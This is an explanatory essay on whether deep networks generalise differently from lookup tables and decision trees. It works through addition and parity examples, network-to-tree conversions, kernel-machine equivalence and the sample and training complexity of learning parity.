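# Does deep learning generalise differently from a large lookup table or decision tree?

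## What is being compared: tables, trees and networks

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and write text. Its models, called deep networks, are stacked layers of simple units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between the units. A trained network also gives correct answers for many inputs that were not among those examples, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the examples are so numerous that almost any new input resembles a stored one. On this view, a network is similar to a very large lookup table, or to a decision tree, an older kind of model that sorts inputs into groups and gives the same answer for every input in a group. Others think training finds compact rules behind the examples. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the phrase "lookup table" for several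 different claims. Adding two numbers is a simple enough task to show how those claims differ.

### Ways to answer 37 + 85

The whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs. Suppose the training data contain 9,000 of these pairs, picked at random, each with its sum, and that 37 + 85 is one of the 1,000 left out.

A lookup table stores input-output pairs. It returns the stored output for a stored input and nothing for any other input, so it is correct on all of the 9,000 pairs but has no answer for 37 + 85. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so contains no answer to 13 × 12.

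People who compare a network to a table usually mean something looser, which Yetman discusses as approximate retrieval. His example is a translator that indexes English words by their letter pairs. It has no entry for "kitty", but "kitty" shares most of its letter pairs with "kitten", so it returns *chaton*. The same method can estimate sums. For 37 + 85, the nearest stored pairs might be 36 + 85, 38 + 85, 37 + 84 and 37 + 86. Their sums are 121, 123, 121 and 123, which average to the correct answer, 122, although the method never adds 37 and 85 themselves. For 150 + 20, the nearest stored pair is 99 + 20, so the method returns something near 119 instead of 170.

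A decision tree uses a sequence of tests to sort each input into a leaf, then returns that leaf's stored answer, normally the average for the training cases that landed there. Suppose the first tests check whether each number's tens digit is 5 or more. Then 37 + 85 lands with all the pairs whose first number is below 50 and whose second is 50 or above, and the leaf's average is about 99. Further tests can narrow the leaf to the thirties and the eighties, with an average of about 119. If the tree keeps growing until every training pair has its own leaf, the missing pair shares a leaf with a neighbour and comes out as 121 or 123. Unlike the table, the tree always returns an answer, but for a missing pair that answer comes from other pairs.

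A tree needs 10,000 leaves, one for each pair of numbers, to get every sum exactly right. Each test concerns one digit, so a leaf that holds both 37 + 85 and 38 + 84, which have the same sum, must also hold 37 + 84, which has a different sum. No leaf can hold two pairs without getting a sum wrong. The exact tree is therefore the lookup table with added tests for finding each entry.

Tree ensembles combine many trees. YDF's *How different machine learning models generalize* (2024) describes a random forest as trees trained with some randomness, and gradient-boosted trees as trees trained one after another, each to predict the errors of those before it. A forest averages its trees' answers, while a boosted ensemble adds them up. Adding helps a great deal here because one tree with 100 leaves for the first number and another with 100 leaves for the second can together represent all 10,000 sums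 exactly. The pair would also get 37 + 85 right if the training data contained other sums with 37 and other sums with 85, though training might not find that pair. A single tree can't use this additive structure in the same way, and *A Cautionary Tale on Fitting Decision Trees to Data from Additive Models* attributes the loss to the averaging inside leaves.

A deep network computes its output using numbers called weights, rather than consulting a list of cases. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training starts from arbitrary weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. The network does the same arithmetic with the same weights for 37 + 85 as for any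 other pair. If it receives the two numbers as quantities, one unit with both weights equal to 1 can add any pair. If it receives them as separate digit symbols, as language models do, it needs a more elaborate computation, and an output of 122 doesn't reveal whether that computation is approximate retrieval or a proper method of adding.

Children learn to add by carrying. To add 37 and 85, they add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1. They then add 3, 8 and the carried 1 to get 12, so the answer is 122. This method uses the hundred sums of single digits and a few lines of instructions, and it works for numbers of any length.

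### Generalisation, coverage and compression

Generalisation is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. The missing thousand pairs test generalisation within the training distribution, because they come from the same source as the other 9,000. A sum such as 137 + 85 is out of distribution, because it comes from a range that the training data don't cover.

Memorisation means fitting a training example in a way that depends on having seen that very example. Case coverage is a weaker and more interesting notion, in which a model's success on each input depends on having stored a sufficiently similar training case. This definition depends mostly on what counts as "sufficiently similar". If the standard is loose enough, every success counts as coverage, and the claim that a model succeeds by coverage can't be proved wrong.

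*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines coverage more strictly, as a property of the dataset alone. Roughly, an input is covered if swapping interchangeable fragments can turn a training example into it. With sums of three numbers, the data may show that 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 lead to the same totals whenever the third number is the same. A model could then answer 5 + 2 + 9 from a stored 3 + 4 + 9. Inputs that no such swap can reach require some other mechanism. This definition lets researchers work out which inputs are covered before testing any model on them.

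Compression means describing the data, or the rule behind it, in fewer bits than a list of the cases would take. A list of the 10,000 sums in order takes 8 bits per sum, or 80,000 bits. The carrying procedure takes about 500 bits for the single-digit sums, plus the bits for its instructions. If both numbers gain a third digit, the list grows to a million entries, but the procedure stays the same.

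### Three questions inside "just a lookup table"

For inputs of bounded length, a table or a tree could compute the same function as the network. Yetman points out that a table can realise any finite function, and a tree with enough leaves can do the same. But a table can also match the carrying procedure for addition, so an equivalent table could exist whether the network adds or retrieves answers. The training data supply only the table entries for the training cases. The entries for new inputs would have to come from running the network, so the finished table would record the network's generalisation without explaining it.

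The comparison depends heavily on whether the network is much smaller than the table. The computer scientist Levesque illustrates this in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) with a person who cannot add but has a book listing the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10^200 entries, more than the number of atoms in the universe, although each question fits on a single page. A pamphlet explaining the carrying procedure would do the same job. Levesque concludes that when there are too many answers to store, the only way to produce them is to take the numbers apart and put the results together, and that doing this is adding.

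The essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives a lower bound on the size of a table. Suppose a program gives correct outputs for N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different strings. A table that represents all of these strings needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits, even with the best possible encoding. For a million inputs that is about 42 million bits, or 5 megabytes, so a smaller program that gives the same correct outputs is not a table in this sense. The program may still compute a function other than the intended one, since the two could agree on the million inputs tested. It may also contain a table. For example, a program that reduces a whole number to its last digit and then looks up that digit's square has ten stored entries and works for every whole number.

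You can't tell from a model's size whether its answer to a new input depends on similar stored cases. For example, a model could store the sums of only the 121 pairs in which both numbers are multiples of ten from 0 to 100, and interpolate between them to get every other sum in that range exactly right. This model would be tiny compared with the full table, but its answers would depend entirely on its stored cases.

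In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) propose testing a model by deleting the training cases around a question, retraining, and asking the question again. If accuracy falls sharply, they call the reasoning case-based. If the model has learned the rule, the deletion should make little difference, as long as the remaining data are sufficient to learn it. In the running task, this would mean removing a whole square of pairs, such as all those with both numbers between 40 and 60, while keeping every number in other sums. Random gaps like the one at 37 + 85 are a much weaker test because the neighbouring pairs remain in the training data.

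Rule-based methods also use stored material, so Hu and colleagues and Levesque each need a way to distinguish them from lookup. Hu and colleagues call the pieces that a method takes as given its unit rules; for carrying, these are the digit sums. They count reasoning as rule-based if the unit rules are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. Levesque varies the size of the stored table and finds that size alone doesn't separate the two. For him, the difference is whether the method extends easily to numbers of any length. Working two digits at a time from a 100 × 100 table is still adding, in base 100. Even a table of all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers is acceptable to him if it serves as one step in a procedure for longer lists. If the task never goes beyond two such numbers and the same table answers it in a single step, he counts that as lookup.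 Levesque's criterion seems better for a question about generalisation, since what counts as a "reasonable size" grows with the training budget.

### The positions and the evidence that could separate them

Cunningham sets out the coverage view in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), which holds that a large language model (a network trained to continue text) succeeds at a task exactly when its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet described the mechanism as "memorization and interpolation" in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024).

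On the procedure view, training is a search for "simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data", as Furman puts it in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). A network generalises because it has found a method, built from small reusable pieces, that also works on inputs beyond the training examples.

The mixed view is that one network holds stored cases, procedures and many heuristics, which are narrow internal rules that give the right output only for some class of inputs. For example, "adding a number that ends in 0 leaves the last digit alone" is a heuristic for sums. Yetman holds roughly this view. He argues that some of what language models do comes from internal representations, which are states that carry usable information about some feature and play a causal part in behaviour. He allows that memorisation may play a part in the rest.

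The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Chollet's textbook chapter, *Future of AI* in Deep Learning with Python, describes a language model as a store of "knowledge and programs" that one queries with a prompt, like a database. A lookup that returns a program is hard to assign to a single category. Yetman counts the buckets of approximate retrieval as learned representations, so on his account a good enough similarity measure already makes a system more than a table.

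One argument starts from the claim that deep networks generalise far better than decision trees but fail in similar ways out of distribution. The first part of this claim depends on the type of data. According to *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks*, networks lead on images, text and audio but fall behind trees on tabular data, such as spreadsheets. It also isn't safe to infer, as people tend to, that the better generalisation is a sign of rules and the shared failures are a sign of stored cases. A model that retrieves cases by a very good measure of similarity would also beat a tree, and a model with a genuine procedure could still fail on inputs that the procedure doesn't cover.

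Four kinds of observation bear on the choice. For the running task, the two pure positions predict roughly this:

| Observation | Coverage | Compact procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples needed | Grow with the number of possible inputs | Enough to show the digit sums and the carry, then few more |
| Size of the model | Grows with the number of cases it handles | Levels off, even for longer numbers |
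| Behaviour off the training data | Errors rise with distance from the nearest cases; a deleted square leaves a hole | Correct inside the deleted square and on longer numbers |
| Internal mechanism | Parts that respond to particular cases or neighbourhoods | Parts that compute the carry and serve every sum that needs one |

Failure on very long numbers is poor evidence for coverage, because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps per pass and may run out of them. Failure inside a deleted square is better evidence, because the numbers there are of ordinary length. To establish the internal mechanism, researchers need to find a part of the network whose activity tracks the carry and show that disabling it causes errors in sums that need a carry but not in others. The mixed view is compatible with almost any pattern of results in the table, so it is testable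 only once its proponents specify which inputs a given network handles by stored cases, which by heuristics and which by a procedure.

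## Rewriting a trained network as a tree or a table

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, proved that one can rewrite a trained network as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. This does not settle whether networks generalise differently from trees, because the proof applies equally to a network that carries digits correctly and to one that has memorised its training set.

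### From on/off units to leaves

The proof starts from the unit described earlier, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. This is the same as multiplying the total by 1 when it is positive (the unit is on) and by 0 when it is negative (the unit is off). So once you know which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, and its output is a linear function of the input.

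Two such units can work out the carry for two digits, a and b. The first computes a + b − 9, the second computes a + b − 10, and the output is the first minus the second. For 7 + 5 the units hold 3 and 2, so the output is 1. For 4 + 3 both hold 0, so the output is 0. To turn this network into a tree, treat the state of each unit as a yes/no test:

- If a + b is 9 or less, both units are off and the leaf holds 0.
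- If a + b is above 9 but not above 10, only the first unit is on and the leaf holds a + b − 9. Only sums of exactly 10 land here, so the answer is 1.
- If a + b is above 10, both units are on and the leaf holds (a + b − 9) − (a + b − 10), which is 1.

The fourth pattern, with the first unit off and the second on, can't occur. Unlike an ordinary tree, this one has tests that combine several inputs (such trees are called oblique) and leaves that hold linear functions instead of stored answers. An ordinary tree, which tests one digit at a time, needs 19 leaves to get every carry right: one for a first digit of 0, and two for each first digit from 1 to 9.

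With more layers, the same idea needs some matrix notation. Write W₀, W₁ and W₂ for the weights of successive layers. Let A₁ and A₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The output for an input x is then

W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x

The first-layer tests check the signs of W₀x, and the results determine A₁. The second-layer tests check the signs of W₁A₁W₀x. These are also linear tests on the original input, but their coefficients depend on the branch. Their results determine A₂. The matrices to the left of x then multiply out to a single matrix, which Aytekin calls the effective matrix, and the leaf stores this matrix. Each hidden unit adds one level to the tree, so d hidden units give up to 2^d leaves.

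Aytekin's first experiment uses a network with two hidden layers of two units each. He trained it on 5,000 points of the curve y = x², with x between −2.5 and 2.5. His units multiply negative totals by 0.3 instead of 0, which changes the numbers but not the argument. Four units give 16 possible leaves, but many of the paths contradict themselves. For example, one branch establishes that x is below −1.16 and then asks whether x is below 0.32. Removing the impossible paths leaves five, and these describe the network completely:

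| Range of x | Output | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | x = −2 gives 4.12 (correct: 4) |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | x = −0.5 gives 0.38 (correct: 0.25) |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | x = 0.2 gives −0.03 (correct: 0.04) |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | x = 0.5 gives 0.37 (correct: 0.25) |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | x = 2 gives 4.11 (correct: 4) |

Converting a network this small shows what it has learned. It approximates the curve with five straight pieces, and the outer two continue in a straight line beyond the training range. It has neither learned a rule for squaring nor stored the 5,000 points. Aytekin points out that the boundaries between the pieces aren't symmetrical around zero, so the network hasn't learned the curve's symmetry either.

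The method soon becomes impractical. A first layer of 64 units already gives 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. The number of inputs limits how many of these branches can occur. With two inputs, each unit splits a plane along a line, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, one for each branch that can occur. With 64 or more inputs, all 2^64 branches can occur, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

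### Building only the branches that data reach

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that avoids most of this growth. RENTT runs a dataset through the network, records which on/off patterns occur, and builds branches only for those patterns. On that dataset, the tree's outputs match the network's up to rounding error.

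On three small tabular datasets, the running time of an earlier exact algorithm grew roughly as the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while RENTT's grew as a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Memory limits RENTT more than running time does. Monke and colleagues extend their fitted lines to project that a network with 10,000 hidden units, which is small by modern standards, would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes. Their software handles only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The resulting trees are hard to read because each test combines many features, so the researchers summarise them with scores for how much each feature contributes.

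If a new input produces a pattern that no earlier input produced, the pruned tree has no branch for it. Monke and colleagues note that one could add the branch, but only by keeping the original network and going back to its weights. So a tree that records only the patterns in the data has the same gap as a lookup table, whereas the network's weights define an output for every pattern, including those no example has produced.

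### Why the tree doesn't explain the learning

An ordinary tree learner builds a tree from the top down. It picks the test that best separates the training cases, uses it to split them into two groups, and repeats this within each group. The training cases that reach a leaf determine its answer, so every leaf must have at least one.

A tree converted from a network can have leaves that contain no training data but still give an answer. Aytekin found some after converting a network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Their answers come from weights that training adjusted to fit examples in other leaves.

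In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) worked out how this sharing operates. They studied locally constant networks, in which the on/off pattern alone determines the output, so each leaf holds a constant, as in an ordinary tree. They proved that these networks and oblique trees can represent the same functions, and that M units are enough for a tree with 2^M leaves. With 20 units, the tree has about a million leaves and about a million tests, all derived from 20 sets of weights.

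The drawback is that the tests are no longer independent. If two paths differ in the answer to a single earlier test, the weights of the next tests on those paths can differ only by a multiple of the earlier test's weights. A network with M units can therefore represent only some of the trees of depth M. Lee and Jaakkola regard this restriction as an advantage because it makes overfitting harder.

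They tested this on 41,127 molecules labelled for activity against HIV. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The locally constant network scored 0.728, while single trees trained by three other methods scored between 0.544 and 0.636. Its test score kept improving as the trees got deeper, while the other methods soon overfitted. All of these models are trees in the mathematical sense, so the gap must come from how training and weight sharing determined which tree was learned. However, a random forest scored 0.796, so sharing weights isn't the only way to generalise better than a single tree.

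The theorem doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks, whose leaves hold linear functions, but those networks reuse weights across leaves in the same way. Because of this reuse, Aytekin's result shows little about learning. It describes the function that training produced, and a tree learner given the same data would usually produce a different one, with different answers for new inputs.

### Smooth units and transformers

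Aytekin claims that the equivalence holds for any activation function, the function that a unit applies to its total. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, this is true only in a weak sense. A smooth curve has no straight segments, so Aytekin treats it as having infinitely many, and a single unit then produces infinitely many branches. He concedes that this "might not be a useful result". Approximating the curve with a few straight segments makes the tree inexact, and Monke and colleagues warn that the tree's size grows exponentially with the number of segments.

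Transformers, the networks behind current language models, raise further problems. Aytekin covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, but not attention, the operation that sets how much each word draws on every other word in a transformer. Attention computes these proportions from the input and multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input, so the result isn't linear even if every on/off state is fixed. Transformers also usually rescale their internal values by a spread computed from the current input, whereas Aytekin's treatment of normalisation assumes a linear step that can be merged into the weights after training. Many transformers also use smooth units.

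So his construction doesn't give an exact finite tree for a standard transformer. A weaker version holds if the units are ReLUs and you freeze the attention proportions and the rescaling at their values for one particular text. The rest of the computation is then linear for each on/off pattern of the units. A tree with one leaf for every text up to a fixed length would be exact, but it would just be a lookup table.

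### Copying a tree into a network

Converting a tree into a network increases the size much less. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, showed that any classification tree or random forest with n nodes has an equivalent three-layer network with a number of units proportional to n. The first layer has a unit for each condition in the tree. The second has a unit for each leaf, which switches on only when all the conditions on the path to that leaf hold. The third adds up the leaf units for each class. A network can therefore implement a tree, with one unit per leaf, and nobody could tell this from its outputs alone.

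Some networks can't be rewritten as a tree of similar size. One example is a network that decides whether an odd number of 20 bits are 1. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a tree has to test all 20 on every path and needs 2^20 leaves, about a million. A network needs only about 20 units in its first layer. Unit k switches on when at least k of the bits are 1. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracting those of the even-numbered units gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even count.

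Kumano and Akutsu also consider binary decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches can merge again. For the same task, the number of nodes in a diagram grows only in proportion to the number of bits, because the diagram only has to keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even. The tree uses the same kind of yes/no tests, but it is much larger because branches that reach the same intermediate result can't merge, so each must repeat the remaining tests.

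The copying result assumes a finite set of possible inputs, so a network can imitate a tree's sudden jump with a steep slope between neighbouring inputs. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, dropped that assumption and studied networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the overall size of their weights. No such network can reproduce the jumps exactly, but it can still reproduce the tree's decisions, because a smooth score with a cut-off can pick out exactly the same box of inputs.

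We can measure how much of its potential tree a real network uses by counting its linear regions, the parts of the input space on which the network computes a single linear function. Kumano and Akutsu summarise two earlier results. Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the number of regions a network can represent grows exponentially with its depth. But Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that, with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a curve through the input space grows only linearly with the number of units.

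The second result concerns networks before training. The evidence here on trained networks comes from small models. Aytekin's x² network used 5 of its 16 patterns, and Monke and colleagues found that some of their trained networks were a single linear function on the data. Using RENTT wouldn't settle the question for large networks, because each data point reaches one leaf, so the tree never has more leaves than data points. Even finding one region per training example wouldn't prove memorisation, because the regions would still share weights.

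### The network as a weighted sum of its training examples

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argues that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, a claim that comes closer to the lookup-table view. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and answers a new input with a weighted sum over them, using a function called the kernel to measure how similar the input is to each one. Domingos describes it as a method that "simply memorizes the data".

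The argument follows the training process. A small step of gradient descent on training example xₙ changes the weights, and this also changes the output for some other input x. The size of that change depends on how far the two outputs rely on the same weights. To measure this, take the gradient of each output with respect to the weights and multiply the two gradients together as an inner product. Domingos calls the running total of these products over training the path kernel. Morel, in lecture slides on the formula, writes the trained network's output in a form equivalent to

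f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt

Here f₀ is the network before training, N is the number of examples, Kₜ is the inner product at time t, and ℓ′ₙ(t) is the rate at which the error on example n changes with the output at time t.

The formula doesn't prove that networks retrieve cases, because a sum over training examples can express a general rule. In the addition task, a single unit that computes w₁a + w₂b can be trained on the 9,000 sums, with both weights starting at zero. Its gradient is (a, b), so the kernel between 37 + 85 and the training example 20 + 30 is 37 × 20 + 85 × 30, or 3,290. After training, the unit's answer to 37 + 85 is a weighted sum of 9,000 such kernel values, and it is also exactly 1 × 37 + 1 × 85. The same unit gives 170 for 150 + 20, which averaging the nearest stored sums got badly wrong.

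A further objection for deep networks is that training also determines the similarity measure. The gradients depend on the current weights, so Kₜ changes as the network learns. If a network came to represent carries, two sums could be similar under its kernel because both need a carry, even if their digits are quite different. The kernel would then contain whatever rule the network had found. Domingos's talk slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, allow for this by describing the kernel as "predefined or learned". The error term is also inside the integral, so a training example's weight can depend on the question, whereas a standard kernel machine gives each example a fixed coefficient.

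The equivalence also has technical limits. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* points out that Domingos's version assumes infinitely small training steps. The same paper describes the equivalence as very well supported for infinitely wide networks. In the standard analysis of those networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, so the comparison to a memory with a built-in similarity measure is fairer for them than for the finite networks people use.

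### What size can rule out

Well before these theorems, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine with a giant table of every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. The machine would pass an hour-long conversational test, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

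Block's machine is in effect a tree that branches with each remark by the judge. If the judge had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of 100 turns, the machine would need 10^100 paths. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, so its size is not an objection. Size does matter if the system has to exist. Levesque's book of sums, described earlier, would need 10^100 entries even for sets of ten ten-digit numbers instead of twenty, and no physical system can hold that many separate entries.

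We can apply this to a network without testing every sum. If a network correctly answers 1,000 randomly chosen sums of ten ten-digit numbers, its error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, so it would be correct on nearly all of the 10^100 cases. Even a network with a trillion weights is far too small to store a list of them.

But the argument works only when the answers are correct. A layer of 64 units with random weights and enough inputs has learned nothing, yet it unfolds into 2^64 branches, as many as a trained layer. The ratio of the tree's size to the network's therefore measures how much the architecture reuses its weights.

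A network that answers correctly on a huge range of inputs can't be storing every answer, but it could be storing a smaller set and interpolating well between them, as in the earlier example with 121 stored sums.

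## How many examples each method needs

If a model works from stored cases, the number of training examples it needs should grow with the number of cases it has to get right. Bengio, Delalleau and Simard proved this for decision trees in *Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations* (2010), and argued that models with more layers could avoid this limit. Later work supports their argument for some kinds of target, but not for parity, the example on which trees do worst, at least when the network starts from random weights and is trained in the ordinary way.

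### One example per leaf

Every leaf of an ordinary tree needs at least one training example, so a tree trained on n examples has at most n leaves. If the target function has N separate pieces, and no leaf can cover two of them without error, an exact tree needs at least N leaves and therefore at least N examples. Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 such pieces, one for each pair, so no single tree trained on 9,000 of the pairs can be exact.

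The task of deciding whether an odd number of bits are 1, called parity, is a more extreme case. Suppose the input is a string of d bits and each test in the tree checks one of them. If the path to a leaf checks fewer than d bits, at least one bit is still free, and we can pair up the strings in the leaf that differ only in that bit. One string in each pair is odd and the other is even, so a constant answer is wrong on exactly half of the leaf. A leaf can be entirely right only if its path checks all d bits, in which case it holds a single string. With n distinct examples there are at most n such leaves, so the tree is right on at most n strings plus half of the rest:

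error ≥ 1/2 − n/2^(d+1)

To reach an error of ε, a tree needs at least 2^d(1 − 2ε) examples. For d = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings. A tree trained on 100,000 of them has an error of at least 45 per cent, and reducing the error to 10 per cent takes at least about 839,000 examples, or four-fifths of all the strings.

A lookup table that uses a coin toss for each missing string would get the same score on average. The tree can do worse than a coin toss on strings outside the training data. If a leaf holds two strings and only one is in the training data, the leaf gives both the same answer, which is always wrong for the missing one.

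The problem doesn't require this much data. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a number of examples proportional to d is enough, even if the learner doesn't know in advance which bits count towards the label. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits count, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations. For 20 bits, slightly more than 20 random examples will usually do.

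### Few units, many regions

In the 20-unit parity network described earlier, a string with 13 ones switches on units 1 to 13. The seven odd-numbered units among these each add 1 and the six even-numbered units each subtract 1, so the output is 1. Every input weight is 1, so 20 thresholds and 20 signs are enough to specify the network.

This works because parity depends only on how many bits are 1. Shoshani and Shamir use the same fact to build an exact network from d + 1 ReLUs. A tree can't use this fact, because all the strings in a leaf must agree on every bit checked on the path to it. The 184,756 strings with exactly ten ones all switch on the same ten units in the network, but an exact tree needs a separate leaf for each.

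Bengio and his co-authors attribute the difference to distributed representation, which encodes each input as a combination of features. The number of regions the features can distinguish grows exponentially with the number of features. In Lee and Jaakkola's networks, for example, 20 units define about a million leaves. The model learns each feature from training examples across the input space, so it can give a sensible answer in a region that contains no examples.

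Bengio and his co-authors expected forests to share some of this advantage. Ten trees with eight leaves each have only 80 leaves in total, but each input reaches one leaf per tree, so the combinations of leaves can distinguish up to 8^10 (about a billion) regions. The pair of trees that represented all 10,000 sums with 200 leaves worked this way.

For parity, however, a forest that takes a majority vote needs at least as many leaves in total as a single tree. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* by counting votes. In any leaf, the strings that get the right answer outnumber those that get the wrong one by at most one. For the forest to be right on a string, the right votes must outnumber the wrong ones by at least one. Adding this up over all 2^d strings shows that the forest needs at least 2^d leaves. Summing the trees,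 as boosting does, doesn't help either unless some tree checks all d bits along a path. A sum of shallower trees has no correlation with parity, but a sum with the right sign on every string must have some.

Trees can also represent parity compactly if they are arranged in a cascade, where each tree receives the previous tree's answer as an extra input. The first tree reads the first bit, the second reads that answer and the second bit, and so on, so the cascade keeps the same running record as a binary decision diagram. Lyu and colleagues show that about 400 parameters are enough for 20 bits, while a single tree needs more than 500,000 even if it is allowed to be wrong on a quarter of the strings.

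The same researchers also trained these models on a version of parity with eight inputs, each taking one of four values. A four-layer cascade reached 99 per cent accuracy with 63 leaves, while a forest of 19 trees needed 51,972. But this experiment is weak evidence about generalisation, because there are only 65,536 combinations of values and the 700,000 training points included nearly all of the common ones. The researchers also had to make some values much more common than others, because with uniform inputs no single test helps separate odd from even, so a tree learner has no basis for choosing its first split.

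### Whether training finds the compact network

A small network for parity is useful only if gradient descent can find its weights. Shoshani and Shamir proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of bits that count towards the parity. Before that many steps, the network's output has almost no correlation with the label. Their proof covers a version of gradient descent that starts from random weights and adds a little random noise at each step. It uses the average gradient over all 2^d strings, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

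The reason is that the gradient is tiny almost everywhere. A unit with random weights is about as likely to be on for an odd string as for an even one. If the label depends on all d bits, the average squared correlation between the unit's state and the label is below 6e^(−d/4), which for 100 bits is less than one part in ten billion. Noise overwhelms a signal this small, so the weights wander at random. The gradient is much larger near some good weights, but a random walk is very unlikely to reach them.

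The theorem applies to a simple loss that rewards correlation with the label. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir could prove the result only for a single unit. The theorem's constants are also loose, so after 1,000 steps it guarantees nothing unless more than 124 bits count, and it doesn't settle the 20-bit case. Shoshani and Shamir report that in practice standard methods fail once d is "even moderately large", and they conjecture that the difficulty extends to a very wide range of architectures.

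Bad local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change increases the loss, don't seem to be the main obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies parity in a tree tensor network, a model that combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It shows that no minimum-norm local minimum blocks the way to the solution. From one half-learned state there is a downhill path, but any such path is extremely flat at first. Roughly, the loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power d/2, where d is the number of bits. With 20 bits, a step of 0.1 would reduce the loss by at most about one part in ten billion.

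*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) shows that a network can learn parity if its initial weights are carefully constructed, and Shoshani and Shamir describe later constructions that make the network carry out Gaussian elimination. This is closer to programming the network than to ordinary training. It is also sensitive to noise. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can't learn parities in a polynomial number of steps when there are small amounts of noise in the updates.

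Networks do learn parity when the label depends on only a few bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, where the label was the parity of two, three or four of them. With ordinary training and a suitable learning rate, a wide variety of networks reached 100 per cent accuracy in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n^k, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where n is the length of the string and k is the number of bits that determine the label. This is close to the theoretical minimum for methods that learn from noisy averages.

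The network still needs far more data than the problem requires. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, so about 12 examples contain enough information to identify the right three. Finding them is hard because a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the label no better than a guess with none. In many runs the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient slightly favoured the right bits from the start, and the weights on those bits grew steadily before the error began to fall, so the network wasn't searching at random during this period.

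The limit of one example per leaf doesn't prevent trees from learning these sparse parities, since a tree that tests the right three bits needs only eight leaves. But with uniform inputs, none of those bits gives a useful first split, so a tree learner that chooses one test at a time has no basis for choosing the right bits. The two methods differ here in how they search, and the difference also depends on the inputs. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) shows that networks can learn parities efficiently when some patterns of bits are more common than others and so give a stronger signal.

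### Targets a network can learn in stages

Much of the recent theory compares networks with fixed kernels, whose measure of similarity doesn't change during training, unlike the one in Domingos's formula. The comparison therefore shows how much learning features helps. The usual choice is the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move during training.

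*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each example by replacing a class label with a short group of high-level features, much as a picture might consist of a face, a body and a background. It then replaces each of those features with a group of simpler ones, and repeats this for L levels. Each label or feature can be replaced by any of m interchangeable groups, called synonyms. The network receives only the lowest-level features and has to recover the class.

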